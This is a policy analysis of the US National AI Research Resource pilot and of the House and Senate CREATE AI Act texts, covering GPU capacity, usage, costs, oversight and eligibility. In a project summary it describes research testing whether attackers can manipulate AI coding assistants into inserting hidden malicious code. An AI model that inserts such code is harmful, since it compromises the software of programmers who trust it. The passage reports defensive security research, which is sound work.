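Dahan and colleagues list the GPUs in each federally supported machine in the pilot. Because the chips differ widely in speed, the table below counts them in units of the H100, the NVIDIA chip on which companies trained many of the leading models of 2024 and 2025. It counts an A100 as a third of an H100 and each older or smaller chip as a tenth, which roughly reflects their speed on AI work.

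| Chips | Number | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and Grace Hopper | 1,360 | 1,360 |
| A100 | 904 | 301 |
| A40, V100 and RTX 5000 | 1,232 | 123 |
| Total | 3,496 | 1,784 |

For comparison, xAI said in 2025 that Colossus, its cluster in Memphis, had 200,000 GPUs, most of them H100s or chips of similar or greater speed. If each is counted as one H100, Colossus has about 112 times the capacity of all the pilot's GPUs combined. Companies have since built larger clusters.

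The comparison leaves out the pilot's Intel and other specialised chips, as well as the companies' gifts. If researchers spent all of NVIDIA's cloud pledge and Microsoft's credits at $3 per GPU-hour, and also used the hours from Voltage Park and EleutherAI, they would get nearly 16 million GPU-hours. That is about as much as the machines in the table could deliver in a year, but the companies' pledges were one-time.

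The table also overstates how much computing time the pilot can give researchers. NSF allocates time on some of the same machines through ACCESS, an older programme that serves all of science, so an AI researcher may be competing with a climate modeller for the same chips. The pilot's share could be well below half.

The pilot also falls far short of the task force's plan. The plan's opening target amounted to 22,000 to 27,000 GPUs running around the clock, while the pilot's machines have about 3,500, shared with other users. Some of these are newer chips than the task force could have counted on, which narrows the gap somewhat. The pilot has enough computing for researchers to adapt and test existing models and train small ones, but training a model to rival those of the leading companies would take far more than the whole pilot has.

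### Who has used it

The pilot has grown steadily by NSF's counts. The first 35 projects came in May 2024, and by September 2025 the pilot had supported more than 490 in 49 states and Washington, D.C., according to FedScoop. In the spring of 2026, NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, in all 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. The Fortune article's figure of "more than 600" projects matches this count. By September 2026, NSF reported more than 800 research projects and "over 25" private-sector partners.

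*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), an article for the San Diego Supercomputer Center, gives a figure of about 900 research teams and educators for the pilot's first two and a half years. The difference of about 100 may be teachers with classroom awards, in which case it roughly indicates how many courses have used the pilot.

The pilot took on about 28 projects a month between May 2024 and September 2025, and about 26 a month over the following year. Either a limited supply of machines or a steady flow of good applications could explain why the rate changed so little.

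To tell which it was, one would need to know how many researchers applied and how many hours they requested. NSF says the pilot has demonstrated the demand for national AI infrastructure, but it did not report how many people it turned down in either its anniversary update or its September announcement. A count of awards alone cannot show unmet demand. The evidence is better for research computing in general. *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026), a National Academies study requested by NSF, concluded that the number of users and the cost of hardware were both rising faster than public investment.

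In classrooms, supply may have exceeded demand. Vocareum pledged notebooks for 20,000 students, more than three times the number the whole pilot had reached by spring 2026. Some teachers may not have known about the offer, and the pilot would have expected others to provide technical support themselves or through a teaching assistant.

### Some projects and their results

A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used the pilot to study AI coding assistants, which write software from a user's instructions. Companies make them by training a model on examples of instructions and good answers. The team built a framework called MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could manipulate a model into inserting hidden malicious code into programs that looked normal. NSF reports that the team uncovered a new kind of security risk, in which the attacker targets the AI system instead of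 the finished software. A programmer who trusted the assistant could unknowingly install the attacker's code. The result is directly useful for AI safety, and a university could obtain it without training a leading model from scratch.

The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University is meant to let researchers across the country study the inner workings of large language models. Companies that sell access to a model normally show customers only its answers, but interpretability researchers need the numbers it computes along the way. Large models also do not fit on an ordinary laboratory computer. The Fabric will run models on DeltaAI, a cluster in Illinois, and give outside researchers access to these numbers. NSF still described this in the future tense in its anniversary update, so the project is better evidence of what the pilot makes possible than of what it has found.

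With only a small start-up allocation, researchers at Cornell University built KnotGym, a simulated three-dimensional world in which AI systems look at images of ropes and try to tie, untie or reshape knots. They tested several approaches and found that the systems did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex. They presented the work at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences.

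NSF featured five projects to advertise the programme, so they are weak evidence about the average project. Two concern the security or inner workings of AI models. The others include a model that identifies farm pests from photographs and one that helps plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer.

The share of all projects that deal with safety is harder to determine, because NSF's headline figures do not separate safety from other subjects. The 35 projects of May 2024 all came from the call on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but they covered a diverse range of topics, of which the safety of language models was only one (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2024). Even if all 35 counted as safety research, they would make up less than 5 percent of the 800 projects supported by September 2026. Later rounds added more, including a University of Utah study of whether language models remain trustworthy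 after engineers compress them to run on cheaper hardware. The pilot publishes each project's title and abstract, so someone could sort them by hand, but many would be hard to classify. For example, a study that makes a medical model more reliable might count as safety research or as medicine.

### What it costs, and who will run it

NSF has not given a single cost for the pilot. Much of what researchers use is time on machines that NSF bought for other purposes, and companies donate much of the rest. The NSF office that runs the pilot spent $249 million on all its programmes in fiscal year 2025, which began on 1 October 2024 (NSF, 2026). The pilot's cost is an unknown part of that, plus contributions from other agencies.

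The budget requests that NSF sends to Congress are no more specific. They give a total for AI, most of which goes to research grants, institutes and education:

| Fiscal year | NSF funding for AI |
|---|---|
| 2024, planned spending | $635.65 million |
| 2025, planned spending | $965.18 million |
| 2026, request | $655.23 million |
| 2027, request | $655.23 million |

The AI chapter of NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) commits the agency to moving the NAIRR "beyond the pilot stage" but does not give it separate funding. The request would cut NSF's AI spending by about a third from its 2025 level. It also includes $81.45 million to continue building a new supercomputing facility at the University of Texas that may later provide computing to NAIRR users.

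These requests are a poor guide to how much money NSF will have. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* shows that Congress gave the agency more than twice what the president had requested for 2026, and only 3 percent less than in 2025. As of its April 2026 request, NSF had not decided how much of the 2026 money would go to AI.

The clearest commitment of money so far is for the NAIRR Operations Center. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) opened a competition for it on 2 September 2025, six weeks after the AI Action Plan. Full proposals were due on 4 February 2026. On 1 September the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won $35 million over five years and would run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

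The Operations Center will do much of what the task force wanted from the Operating Entity. It will build a single website for applicants, coordinate the providers, train and support users, and take over suitable work from the pilot. But its award averages $7 million a year, while the task force had budgeted $60 million to $70 million a year for the Operating Entity. The award pays for coordination and does not buy new chips, so the centre will have to offer whatever NSF, other agencies and companies provide.

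Both winners also supply machines to the NAIRR. San Diego runs Expanse and Voyager, and Texas runs Lonestar6, Frontera and Vista, which has more of the newest chips than any other machine on the pilot's list. Both centres therefore have an interest in how the NAIRR directs users and presents its results. But they know the work better than almost anyone, and NSF would have struggled to find a qualified bidder without such an interest. Dan Stanzione, the head of the Texas centre, had also served on the task force that designed the NAIRR.

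Two other NSF programmes will work with the centre. In July 2026 NSF announced $83 million in awards for data systems, and in August it started a $100 million programme of state and regional computing hubs. The hubs could add computing capacity, but NSF will run them separately, so their budget is not part of the NAIRR's.

### Has the pilot worked?

The House substitute would make a permanent NAIRR depend on a finding that the pilot succeeded. NSF planned only a narrow evaluation for fiscal year 2026, if it had the resources. In its evaluation plan, it proposed to ask either what lessons the pilot offered for the design of a full NAIRR or what early results it had produced. It would answer the chosen question for a single subject, either trustworthy AI, human health, or the environment and infrastructure. The plan mentioned interviews, document review and descriptive statistics as methods.

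NSF invited proposals for the Operations Center without waiting for the evaluation's findings, a month before the fiscal year of the evaluation began. By early December 2026, no findings were publicly known. Any findings could still influence how the centre works, but not whether NSF moves beyond a pilot.

The case for the pilot therefore rests mainly on the number and geographic spread of its awards. Hundreds of teams across the whole country have applied for computing and received it, which shows that the application system works on a modest scale. The spread matters because the programme is meant to reach people outside a few rich institutions. But a state can appear on the map because of a single award to its largest university, and the total does not show how many awards went to small colleges or how the computing hours were divided. The pilot also serves famous scientists with other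 sources of support, such as Baker.

It is also unclear how many of these projects would have happened anyway. Some researchers could have applied for time on the same machines through ACCESS, which does not require an existing grant. Others might have bought a few thousand dollars' worth of cloud time, or waited for a place on a university cluster. NSF says the work "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible", which is plausible for a project that needs 50,000 GPU-hours but less so for one that needs 500.

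A stronger test would compare teams that narrowly won an award with teams that narrowly missed out, because progress reports from the winners alone cannot show what they would have done without one. If the winners went on to publish more, or attempted work that the others had to abandon, some of the difference could be attributed to the pilot. NSF could make this comparison, since it has the reviewers' scores and could follow both groups.

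## The House bill of 2025 and its rewriting in June 2026

The House bill that Obernolte and Beyer introduced in March 2025 would have required NSF to establish the NAIRR within one year after the bill became law, whether or not the pilot had worked. Fifteen months later, the House substitute made the NAIRR depend on the pilot's success. The substitute also removed most of the bodies that would have supervised the NAIRR and all the rules that would have steered computing time towards safety research.

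### The bill as introduced

The introduced text, available through GovInfo, kept most of the structure of the 2023 bill. The Computing Research Association's post *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) described the two bills as similar except for one new section on donations.

A steering subcommittee would have set the direction, approved the operating plan, reviewed the budget and helped to choose the Operating Entity. The head of the White House science office would have chaired the subcommittee and picked its members from the agencies on an existing interagency committee on AI. A Program Management Office at NSF, with at least three full-time employees, would have overseen the daily work. The office would have had to check the Operating Entity's performance at least once a year and replace it if its work was unsatisfactory.

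The bill would also have required the subcommittee to define performance indicators for the NAIRR as a whole, measure it against them at least once a year, and publish a summary of the results with any changes it recommended. The subcommittee would also have overseen periodic independent assessments. The bill did not specify the indicators, so the subcommittee could have counted users, hours delivered or published papers.

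The bill required the NAIRR to offer a minimum set of resources if Congress provided the money. The computing had to include commercial clouds, machines on providers' own premises and an interface for querying AI models. The NAIRR also had to offer a shared collection of data, code and models, along with training, technical support and a catalogue of open testbeds. NSF would have explored ways to give researchers access to federal statistics.

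The sponsors had toned down the language on diversity. The 2023 bill called for outreach to groups historically underrepresented in science and engineering, but the 2025 bill called only for outreach "to increase participation in STEM fields". In its opening findings, the sponsors still attributed "insufficient diversity" among AI researchers to a lack of computing and data. The House substitute has no findings and no outreach requirement.

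### Private donations

The new section 5605, a single sentence, authorised the NAIRR to accept "donations of cash, services, and personal property from the private sector". In law, personal property means movable things such as computers, rather than land and buildings. According to CRA, the sponsors said the NAIRR could achieve its impact "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure". They expected partners to contribute cloud computing, storage, datasets, models and teaching tools.

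CRA attributed both the donation section and the lack of authorised funding to the budget cuts then expected in Washington, and doubted that gifts could fully replace federal money. The pilot supports that doubt, since the largest corporate gift was unavailable to most applicants by September 2025.

The NAIRR would be a programme without its own bank account, and the bill did not say whether NSF or the Operating Entity would hold donated cash. The bill also set no limits on the conditions a donor could attach. If a chip company had offered $10 million for research that used only its own chips, NSF would have had no rule in the bill for deciding whether to accept.

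The House substitute leaves out the section but keeps in-kind contributions. NSF would have to set up a process to accept them and seek partners in industry, universities and civil society. The pilot already runs on such gifts without any statute, so companies could continue contributing chips and cloud credits much as they do now. NSF would lose only the explicit permission to take cash, and would have to rely on whatever general powers it has to accept money.

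### A shorter version of the 2024 text

Most of the wording of Obernolte's substitute comes from the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5077* (2024) rather than from the bill he had introduced. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, had offered that amendment to the earlier House bill, and the committee adopted it in September 2024. DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024), a law firm's summary of the committee's meeting, quotes her as saying that the amendment would give NSF "additional flexibility" and fit the programme better into existing interagency structures.

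Obernolte and Beyer returned to something close to the original 2023 wording for the bill they introduced in 2025. In June 2026 Obernolte started from the 2024 text instead and cut it from 26 pages to 13. The resulting House substitute kept some remnants of the longer text. For example, it defines "Federal laboratory", but its new sections never use the term. The 2024 text used it to describe who could sit on advisory boards, which the substitute omits.

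The three texts differ most on these points:

| | Committee text, September 2024 | House bill as introduced, March 2025 | House substitute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to establish the NAIRR | If the pilot is successful and money is available; no deadline | Within one year | If the pilot is successful; no deadline |
| Steering subcommittee | Yes | Yes | No |
| Operating Entity | Required | Required | Optional |
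| Performance indicators and independent assessment | Required | Required | None |
| Reserved share of computing for safety and related subjects | None | Required | None |
| Priority for those subjects when computing is scarce | Optional | Required | None |
| Safety review of applications and audits of research | Required | Required | None |
| Authorised funding | $430 million a year | None | None |

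### The success condition

The condition made more sense in 2024, when the pilot was less than eight months old and Congress had some reason to wait for results before making it permanent. By June 2026 the pilot had run for more than two years, and NSF had already held a competition for an organisation to run the next stage.

The substitute would not require the director to consult anyone about whether the pilot had succeeded, or to publish the reasons for the decision. The director could lawfully call the pilot a success because it has supported hundreds of projects across all 50 states, or a failure because it has about 3,500 GPUs when the task force's plan implied at least 22,000 at opening. The text identifies the pilot by the executive order that President Trump revoked, but this probably matters little, because the order is cited only to show which programme Congress means.

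Even if the pilot were found successful, the bill would not set a deadline either, so a director who approved of the pilot could still delay establishing the NAIRR.

The substitute avoids locking in a programme that has failed by leaving the whole decision to NSF, the agency that runs it. The aim is reasonable, but Congress could achieve it and still bind NSF, for instance by requiring the director to publish a finding within six months, based on measures named in the law.

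### Who would run it, and who would check

The substitute removes the steering subcommittee, the Program Management Office and the advisory committees. NSF's director would oversee the NAIRR, coordinating with the existing interagency committee on AI. This simpler structure addresses the American Action Forum's complaint about overlapping responsibilities in the 2023 bill. NSF would also have more freedom to adjust the arrangements as technology and budgets change.

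The same cuts remove most of the outside scrutiny, leaving the substitute with no performance indicators or independent assessment. The substitute adds the NAIRR to the AI programmes that agencies are to "support, coordinate, and assess" under the 2020 law, but sets no measures or timetable for this and requires no public report. NSF would have to publish only a summary of the kinds of resources in the pool, where they came from, and any issues with them.

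The Operating Entity's tasks still include writing a public annual report on performance, so it would be reviewing its own work. But under the substitute the director "may" appoint an Operating Entity, where the 2024 text used "shall". If the director did not appoint one, the bill would not require anyone to write the report, maintain the website for applicants or train users. Checking that the Operating Entity keeps to its contract is also optional for the director, although the bill keeps a general duty to oversee the NAIRR.

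This may make little difference in the short term, because NSF has already hired the San Diego and Texas supercomputing centres to run its operations centre and might name them as the Operating Entity. However, the substitute requires the Operating Entity to be a "nongovernmental organization", and both centres belong to state universities. The text does not specify whether this excludes state institutions or only federal ones. NSF would probably decide that it excludes only federal ones, since excluding state institutions would rule out many of the organisations best able to do the work.

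The substitute gives other agencies a somewhat larger role. The introduced bill authorised the agencies on the steering subcommittee to give resources or money. The substitute extends this to every agency on the interagency committee, "as practicable and appropriate". It also directs the Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support the NAIRR, with the same qualification. These clauses make it easier for agencies to help but would hardly force them to, since an agency with a tight budget could decide that a contribution was not practicable.

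### Computing for safety research

The bill as introduced kept the 2023 bill's rules favouring research on safety and related subjects, such as privacy and security. It reserved "a significant percentage" of each year's computing for projects mainly about these subjects, and gave those projects priority when researchers asked for more computing time than the NAIRR had.

Suppose the NAIRR had 10 million GPU-hours to give in a year and received good proposals for 20 million, including 4 million for safety research. If it halved every request, safety projects would get 2 million hours. Under the priority rule, they could have received all 4 million, leaving 6 million for everyone else. The reserved share would have added little here, because even 2 million hours is 20 percent of the total, which NSF could reasonably have called significant. It would have mattered more in a year when few safety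 researchers applied, because NSF would have had to seek out projects.

Both rules had the same weakness as the 2023 bill, because the list of subjects ended with any other topic in the public interest. In the example, suppose half of the other requests, or 8 million hours, qualified on that ground. Projects with priority would then be asking for 12 million hours, more than the NAIRR had. If it cut all their requests in proportion, safety projects would get about 3.3 million hours, less than the 4 million they requested but well above the 2 million they would get without priority.

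The House Science Committee had already weakened these rules in 2024. Its text dropped the reserved share and changed "shall" to "may" for the rest, so NSF could favour safety research but did not have to. Obernolte and Beyer restored the binding version in 2025. The House substitute omits both the share and the priority rule, including the optional wording from 2024.

NSF could still choose to favour safety research, as it did in the pilot's first call, but it has since given the subject less prominence. A binding rule would have limited how far a later director could reduce that prominence.

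The substitute also changes the NAIRR's official purposes. The introduced bill had four, including support for "the testing, benchmarking, and evaluation" of AI systems. The substitute lists only advancing AI research and research that uses AI, developing workforce skills and expanding research capacity. A team that wanted to test a company's model for dangerous behaviour could argue that this was AI research, but it could no longer cite a purpose written for testing.

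#### Safeguards on the research itself

The substitute omits several provisions of the introduced bill. One required a process for reviewing applications, and another required a process for auditing the NAIRR's resources and the research people did with them. Both processes had to cover safety and security. The substitute also omits the provisions for reporting breaches of scientific integrity anonymously and for setting minimum security standards for all users.

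The work of the Louisiana team that used the pilot to study attacks on coding assistants shows why reviewing the research matters. It helps defenders, but a similar project could produce a model that writes malicious code and release it carelessly. The introduced bill would have required someone to consider this risk before granting computing time, although it did not say what should count as too dangerous. The substitute would allow NSF to consider the risk but would not require it to do so.

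NSF would still have to review the NAIRR's resources, such as its datasets and models. The introduced bill mentioned only ethics and privacy for this review, and the substitute adds security, safety, civil rights and civil liberties. But it requires NSF to conduct the review "pursuant to section 5603", which now covers only who may use the NAIRR, open-source software, fees and research security. In the 2024 text, that section held the rules on safety reviews and audits. Obernolte's version omits those rules while keeping the reference, so NSF would have to write its own criteria.

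The rewritten bill also keeps training for new users, which would cover safety, ethics, privacy, civil rights and trustworthiness. This training is one of the tasks of the optional Operating Entity. It may help a careful researcher avoid a mistake, but it would not give safety projects computing time or stop reckless research.

#### Why the rules went

Neither Obernolte nor the committee is known to have given a reason for dropping the safety rules. At the markup, Obernolte said the NAIRR gives researchers and students what they need "to develop safe and trustworthy AI", according to Roll Call. House Science Committee Democrats' record lists only two amendments to the bill, Obernolte's substitute and Foushee's addition, so no member formally proposed restoring the rules. In her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), Rep. Zoe Lofgren said she was pleased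 the committee had advanced all ten bills.

Her 2024 argument for flexibility is the closest thing to an explanation. It could account for changing "shall" to "may", but not for dropping the optional language too, since optional language does not bind NSF. Obernolte may have wanted a bill short enough that nobody would object to it.

Members may also have thought that safety fit better in other bills. At the same meeting, the committee approved a bill for the federal centre that tests AI models. According to *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, the committee accepted her amendment adding interpretability research to that bill, and another supporting independent testing of AI in a bill on workforce training. These measures could strengthen safety work, but unlike the CREATE AI Act as introduced,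 they do not reserve any of the NAIRR's computing for university researchers.

### The Foushee amendment and the missing official text

The committee posted the substitute on 22 June and adopted it three days later. The only known change was Foushee's amendment, which extended the open-source clause to contributed resources and called for interoperability, meaning that systems from different suppliers can work together.

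Interoperability would make it easier for research teams to move jobs between the NAIRR's systems. The pilot's machines use chips from several makers, and a team whose software runs on only one kind may have to rewrite it if its machine is full or a company withdraws. The open-source part could be awkward for donor companies, which may not want to publish the code of their commercial products. But NSF would only have to issue guidelines that encourage interoperability and open source as far as practicable, so a company could decline to follow them and still contribute.

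Readers have to combine the two documents to see the bill as the committee approved it. As of early September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB2385*, a later record of the bill's progress, listed no committee report and no new text. A committee report normally explains what a bill would do and why the committee approved it, so if the committee publishes one, the report may explain why the safety rules were dropped.

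### The authorised sum

Eshoo's bill named no sum for the NAIRR when she introduced it, but in 2024 the House committee accepted Lofgren's substitute, which authorised $430 million a year for 2025 to 2030. The total of $2.58 billion was almost exactly what the task force had proposed. The Senate committee's version of the same year had no such figure, according to DLA Piper. The House sponsors left the figure out of both texts of H.R. 2385.

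Tight budgets may explain the decision in 2025, but they are a weaker explanation for June 2026, because at the same meeting the committee approved a bill on AI education, H.R. 5351, that authorises large sums for NSF. The Congressional Budget Office puts the authorisation at about $1.1 billion a year from 2027 to 2031. It estimates that NSF would spend $2.8 billion by the end of 2031 and $2.1 billion later if Congress appropriated the full amounts.

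No CBO estimate for the 2026 version of the CREATE AI Act is publicly known. If the CBO produces one, it will have to guess how large a NAIRR the director would choose to build, because the bill contains no figure. Supporters can therefore say that the bill authorises no new spending, which may help it pass, but not how much computing it would provide.

The lack of a specified sum also puts funding for NSF's other work at risk. CRA warned in 2025 that if Congress passed the bill without appropriating money for it, NSF would have to fund it from its existing budget. One change in the substitute makes this slightly more likely, because it drops the phrase that made the introduced bill's list of required resources "subject to the availability of appropriations". Once the director had established the NAIRR, NSF would have to provide computing, data, models and the other listed resources from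 whatever money it had.

NSF would still decide how much to provide. Spending $430 million a year would take about two-thirds of the $655 million it has requested for all its AI work in 2027, and research grants would suffer badly. Paying only for the operations centre, at an average of $7 million a year, would take about 1 percent of that request, and NSF would rely on existing machines and gifts for the rest. Either amount could satisfy the bill, but with no new money, NSF would have good reason to stay near the lower one.

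### "Conforming and technical changes"

The House Science Committee's summary of the markup says that Obernolte's substitute "makes conforming and technical changes to the bill". In legislative drafting, a technical change usually corrects an error such as a misprint or a wrong section number, and a conforming change adjusts other laws to fit the new one.

The introduced bill defined the NAIRR by referring to a "section 5601(g)" that did not exist. The substitute corrects this to section 5106(g) of the 2020 law. It also amends the statutes governing the Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to mention the NAIRR.

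Calling the changes to this bill technical is wrong, because they remove a one-year deadline, make a national programme conditional on one official's judgement and delete a reserved share of its computing. The House Science Committee probably did not mean to hide anything, since it used the same words for all eight substitutes it adopted that day, but someone who relied on the summary would be misled in much the same way. The committee's web page for the bill, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026), summarises its aims in general terms that would fit either text.

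The rewriting also introduced errors. A new clause requires staff hired "under this subsection" to be citizens, nationals or lawful permanent residents of the United States, but the power to hire them is in the previous subsection. The House could correct that with a few words. Fixing the reference to safety rules that are no longer in the bill would take more work, because someone would have to write the rules again.

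## The Senate bill of April 2026 and how it differs from the House text

The Senate bill would require NSF to establish the NAIRR within a year, whether or not the pilot had succeeded, while the House substitute leaves that choice to NSF's director. The four senators who introduced the bill in April 2026 had also introduced the 2023 version, but Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, replaced Heinrich as the group's leader. By June, BillTrack50 also listed Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Chuck Schumer of New York, the Senate Democratic leader, bringing the total to three sponsors from each party. LegiScan lists 26 Democrats and 9 Republicans as sponsors of the House bill.

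*Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), from the Office of Senator Todd Young, gives the sponsors' different reasons for wanting the NAIRR. Young wanted to keep the United States ahead of China, while Booker wanted to stop "a small number of large companies" from being the only ones to shape AI research. Rounds mentioned South Dakota's universities and President Trump's AI Action Plan. One bill can serve all these aims because it lets NSF make almost every decision about how the computing is used.

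### What NSF would have to do

The one-year deadline would probably be easy to meet. The bill takes its definition of the NAIRR from the 2020 law that ordered the task force's study, which describes a system that gives researchers and students computing, datasets, educational tools and support. The pilot and the new operations centre already come close to this, so NSF could comply largely by making permanent what it now runs. The bill sets no minimum amount of computing and no penalty for missing the deadline.

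A Program Management Office would oversee the NAIRR from inside NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which funds supercomputers and other shared research computing. The cyberinfrastructure office also ran NSF's competition for the operations centre, so the programme would stay with people who already know it. NSF's director would appoint a head for the new office, whose staff would draw up a budget, coordinate contributions and write the rules for users. The Senate bill drops the 2023 bill's minimum of three employees, so NSF could staff the office with fewer than three people.

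The office could delegate operational tasks "as needed" to one or more nongovernmental organisations, after a competitive and transparent selection. The House substitute provides for a single Operating Entity. Under the Senate text, NSF could hire one organisation to run the website and another to look after sensitive data, without making either responsible for the whole. The current arrangement would fit both texts reasonably well, since San Diego holds the award for the operations centre and works with Texas as a partner. But the Senate bill also uses the word "nongovernmental", which raises the same doubt about whether centres at state universities qualify.

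The Senate bill would require the director to publish an annual report on the NAIRR's progress even if NSF did all the work itself. The House substitute requires no annual report in that case. The Senate text doesn't define "progress", so NSF could report only the counts of projects and states that it already publishes, and leave out how many researchers it turned down or how long the others waited.

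Unlike the House substitute, the Senate bill also creates an advisory committee. It would assess the whole Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, including its management of the NAIRR, and recommend changes. The committee might notice problems that NSF would rather not put in its own report. But the bill exempts it from the law that normally requires federal advisory committees to hold open meetings and make their records available. The bill also does not require the committee or NSF to publish the recommendations, so researchers and members of Congress might never see them.

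### The two texts compared

The House column below gives the substitute as the House Science Committee amended it in June.

| | Senate bill | House substitute, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Duty or condition | NSF must establish the NAIRR | NSF must establish it if its director finds the pilot successful |
| Deadline | One year after the bill becomes law | None |
| Who runs it | A Program Management Office in NSF, which may delegate tasks to one or more outside organisations | NSF's director, who may appoint one Operating Entity |
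| Outside advice and annual report | Advisory committee; public report by NSF | No advisory committee; public report only if NSF appoints an Operating Entity |
| Who may use it | People at universities, nonprofits, federal research centres, federally funded small businesses and all three branches of government | The same, except that Congress has access only for education and the courts are not listed |
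| Foreign ties | No users who work for or represent the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Institutions may not operate in those countries; NAIRR staff must be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents |
| Open source | NSF encourages it for software that runs the NAIRR and software that users develop with it | NSF encourages it, where practicable, for resources that run the NAIRR or that others contribute |
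| Fees | Optional, with a free tier; NSF may keep the money until it is spent | Optional, with a free tier; NSF may keep the money, with no stated time limit |
| Money | No authorised sum | No authorised sum |
| Safety provisions | None | Review of resources for safety and other concerns; training for users if NSF appoints an Operating Entity |

The current House text treats contributions much as the Senate bill does, so the two are closer on funding than some press coverage suggests. MeriTalk reported in spring 2026 that the House bill would rely on donations from agencies and industry instead of new appropriations, which was a fair account of the bill as introduced.

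### Safety in the press release and in the bill

Young's office says the legislation will "focus on improving the safety, reliability, and trustworthiness of AI" and lists the development of safe and trustworthy AI first among four aims. The Senate text, however, has only two purposes, to advance AI research and to develop the workforce's AI skills, and does not mention the safety or trustworthiness of AI. It deals with security only in protecting research from foreign governments.

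The press release may describe an earlier version of the bill, since the release's aims resemble the task force's goals and the 2023 bill did contain safety rules. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* also credits the bill with two things the Senate text doesn't require: an "AI data commons" and a joint testbed project with the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

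Daniel Colson heads the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies on advanced AI. He expects the bill to provide more resources for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. He regards this work as necessary to prevent a loss of control over very capable systems. The NAIRR could help alignment researchers, since experiments on large models need a lot of computing. But the Senate bill would give them no advantage over applicants in other fields. The House bill as introduced would have reserved part of the computing for safety and related subjects.

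The House substitute does somewhat more for safety than the Senate bill, because it requires NSF to review the NAIRR's resources. The Senate text would allow the Program Management Office to set up such a review but would not require it. Neither text would require anyone to check whether a proposed experiment was dangerous.

### Who could apply

An eligible person may apply for computing time but has no right to receive it. The Senate bill requires NSF to set up an application process, while the House substitute lets NSF decide whether to have one. Neither text gives criteria for choosing between applicants.

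A doctoral student at a state university would normally qualify under both texts, whatever her citizenship, because she is a student in the United States at an institution of higher education. An Iranian citizen studying in Ohio could apply under either text, but the Senate bill would exclude him if he worked for or represented the Iranian government. A student who moved to a laboratory in Germany for a year might lose her eligibility, since both texts require users to be "based in the United States" and neither defines the phrase.

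A safety researcher at a US nonprofit would usually qualify too. Both texts use the definition of a nonprofit institution from a 1980 law on technology transfer. That definition covers organisations that exist exclusively for scientific or educational purposes. A nonprofit that only tests AI models should easily meet it, but one that also campaigns for AI legislation might not, even if its researchers run the same tests. A safety researcher at a large AI company would be ineligible.

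A start-up that has never had federal money could not apply under either text, and neither text has a route for large established businesses. In the same press release, however, Austin Carson of SeedAI, a nonprofit that promotes wider access to AI, argued that codifying the NAIRR would remove obstacles for "startups, and established businesses alike".

The start-up's founders could still work with a university professor who applied for the project, or ask NSF and the White House science office for an exception, which both directors would have to approve. The Senate text lets the directors approve a single "entity", so they could admit this one company. The House text lets them approve only a "category of entity", such as all AI companies with fewer than 50 employees. Approving a category would treat similar companies alike and make favouritism harder, but the directors might hesitate to open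 the NAIRR to thousands of companies to help one with a good project.

The Senate's version of this exception is also broader geographically. The House text requires every institution to be in the United States, including those in a new category. The Senate text requires this of institutions on the ordinary list but not of entities that the directors approve. The directors could therefore admit a British research institute, although only its researchers based in the United States could use the NAIRR.

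A small firm that has received a federal research grant would qualify under both texts, though the money doesn't have to be for AI or even for research. Neither text sets a minimum amount or a time limit, so a $5,000 grant from ten years ago would apparently be enough. Both texts also exempt firms from a federal "affiliation" rule, which counts the employees of other firms under the same control towards a firm's size. Without that exemption, a ten-person company could count as large because its main investor also controlled several bigger companies.

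The two texts differ most clearly in how they treat congressional staff. The Senate bill lists Congress among the eligible institutions, and congressional employees can use the NAIRR if they show a "demonstrable mission-need". That would probably cover a Senate committee aide who wants to test how often several chatbots give wrong answers about voting, so that senators can question the companies at a hearing.

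The House Science Committee's substitute lists executive agencies as eligible users but leaves out Congress. It directs the Operating Entity to make resources available to Congress and its staff only "for the purpose of educating" officials about AI. A congressional aide could therefore learn how a chatbot works but might not get computing time to run tests. NSF would have to decide what counts as education and what counts as research, and if it never appointed an Operating Entity, nobody would be responsible for providing the access. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, is affected in the same way. Its analysts could use the NAIRR for their work under the Senate bill, but only to learn about AI under the House substitute.

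Employees of the federal courts could also apply under the Senate bill if their work required it. The House substitute does not list the courts, and its clause on education does not clearly cover them.

### A university with a campus in China

Under the House text's one-sentence rule on foreign ties, a qualified entity "may not operate within a foreign country of concern". To define such countries, the text cites a *Definitions* section of the U.S. Code that covers China, North Korea, Russia and Iran and allows the Secretary of State to add others. A "qualified entity" is the institution, such as a university, and the substitute makes each user's eligibility subject to this rule.

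On a literal reading, a US university with a campus in Shanghai would be disqualified, along with everyone on its home campus. A biologist in North Carolina who had never worked with anyone in China would lose access because her university's leaders had opened a campus there. This could affect New York University and Duke University, which both founded campuses in China with Chinese partner universities.

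Against this reading, the universities' lawyers could argue that the campus operates in China but the US university does not. Foreign universities generally have to set up such campuses as joint ventures with a Chinese partner, and the venture can be a separate legal body. The argument would be weaker for a study centre or recruiting office that the university ran itself.

The literal reading would also have consequences that the committee is unlikely to have wanted. Executive agencies are qualified entities, and the State Department runs an embassy in Beijing. If operating in China disqualified an institution, no State Department employee could use the NAIRR. The committee more likely wanted to stop institutions from using the NAIRR inside the listed countries or giving people there access to it. But the sentence does not mention use of the NAIRR, so NSF would have to specify that meaning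 in its own rules.

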